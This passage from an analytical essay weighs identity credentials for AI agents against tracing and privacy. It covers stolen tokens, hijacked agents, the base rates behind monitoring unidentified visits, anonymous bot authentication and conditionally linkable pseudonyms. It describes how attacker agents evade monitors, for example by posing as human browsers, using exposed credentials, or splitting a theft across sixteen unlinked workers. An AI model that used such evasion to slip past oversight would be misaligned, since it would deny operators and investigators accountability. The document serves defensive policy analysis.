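Services that only agents use can require an ID from every visitor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that this is harder for services that also have other kinds of visitors. On those services, an attacker's agent can pass as a person using a browser.

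The second premise fails in two ways that need different remedies. The visitors at the marketplace had only copied a name, so requiring a signature would have exposed them at once. Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because they pass every check. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that, once inside, the agents in the July intrusion used exposed service credentials for much of what they did. Some newer protocols tie a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. These protocols don't help if an attacker hijacks the agent itself, as in the worked example, because the agent then uses its own token and key.

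An ID that passes these checks may still not identify anyone. Under the proposal for signed web requests, an agent can abandon its address and switch to another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. If an ID does lead to a named customer, that customer may be the victim of a theft. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

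Supporters of IDs have a good reply to the objection that attackers won't enrol. If most honest agents carry IDs, defenders can concentrate on the few that don't. Suppose that a share h of honest agents and a share a of the attackers' agents have valid IDs. Then

odds of malice without an ID = overall odds × (1 − a)/(1 − h).

If agents make 100,000 visits and 100 are malicious, attacks make up one visit in 1,000. If 90 percent of the honest agents have IDs and no attackers do, attacks make up about one in 100 of the unidentified visits. A monitor that checks only those visits, with the same false-positive rate, would raise a tenth as many false alarms.

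The benefit shrinks quickly if more attackers or fewer honest agents have IDs. If half the attackers' agents have IDs, one in 200 of the unidentified visits is malicious. If attackers get IDs as easily as everyone else, the proportion stays at one in 1,000, and a site that trusts identified visitors will inspect most of the attackers less closely than before. Where an ID requires only a web address, a determined attacker can easily get sixteen. And if only 20 percent of honest agents have IDs, the malicious share of unidentified visits rises by a quarter at most.

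Human visitors weaken the reply further, because they will never carry agent IDs. If the same site also has a million visits from people, 90 percent enrolment among honest agents raises the malicious share of unidentified visits only from one in 11,000 to about one in 10,100. IDs are therefore most useful for services built for agents, such as payment or database interfaces, where the operator can require IDs and check who receives them. On an ordinary website, Cequence's advice to judge visitors by their behaviour is more practical, though Cequence sells tools for doing that.

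### Tracing agents without tracking everyone

An ID that an agent uses everywhere also lets others track its user. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. Months of records from a personal assistant could reveal its user's health, politics and finances. Businesses might use such records to rank customers, and advertisers or governments might try to influence the agents directly. Even an ID without a name can expose someone if it is linked to enough timestamps and other details.

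Giving an agent separate credentials for different parts of its user's life can limit this. South and colleagues suggest one for work and another for personal matters. They also describe credentials that let an agent prove a single fact, for example that it acts for a verified person, without revealing other information.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an agent register with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets certain conditions. The agent can then prove to a website that the anchor accepted it, without revealing which of the anchor's clients it is. The proof includes a code that stays the same whenever that client applies to that site within a set period, so the site can limit each client to one allowance of requests. The site cannot use the code to follow the client to other sites or to link its separate requests. This is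 an early draft by two individuals, who say it has not yet had significant security analysis.

Because of this privacy, a site can limit how much each agent does but can't ban a particular agent or review what it did. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that patterns such as bulk password guessing become harder to detect, and that an attacker can collect many credentials if registration is cheap. Their system would protect reasonably well against a flood of requests, but it would be nearly useless against the sixteen-step theft because it deliberately hides any link between the workers.

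One compromise is a pseudonym that someone can link to a user's identity only under set conditions. Tokens can already carry a random string in place of a user's name, while the issuer keeps a private list of which string belongs to whom. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's legal identity, and in their scam-call case the police get a warrant before they search the providers' logs. Thieves could steal the issuer's list, or a government could force the issuer to hand it over. An issuer could reduce the risk by splitting the key to the list with an independent body, so that neither could identify a user alone.

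Split tasks make such conditions hard to meet. A court would normally want evidence against a person before allowing anyone to open their pseudonym, but the evidence appears only when someone puts the sixteen parts together. If each worker has a different pseudonym at each service, nobody can do that until the pseudonyms are open. An investigation that starts from a known theft avoids part of this problem, because investigators can already identify particular requests from the victim's logs.

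An issuer given sixteen pseudonyms could also disclose only whether they belong to the same customer, without naming anyone. A court might reasonably allow this on weaker evidence than it would require for a name. The method would fail, though, if the attacker had registered the workers under sixteen false identities or with different issuers that don't compare their lists.
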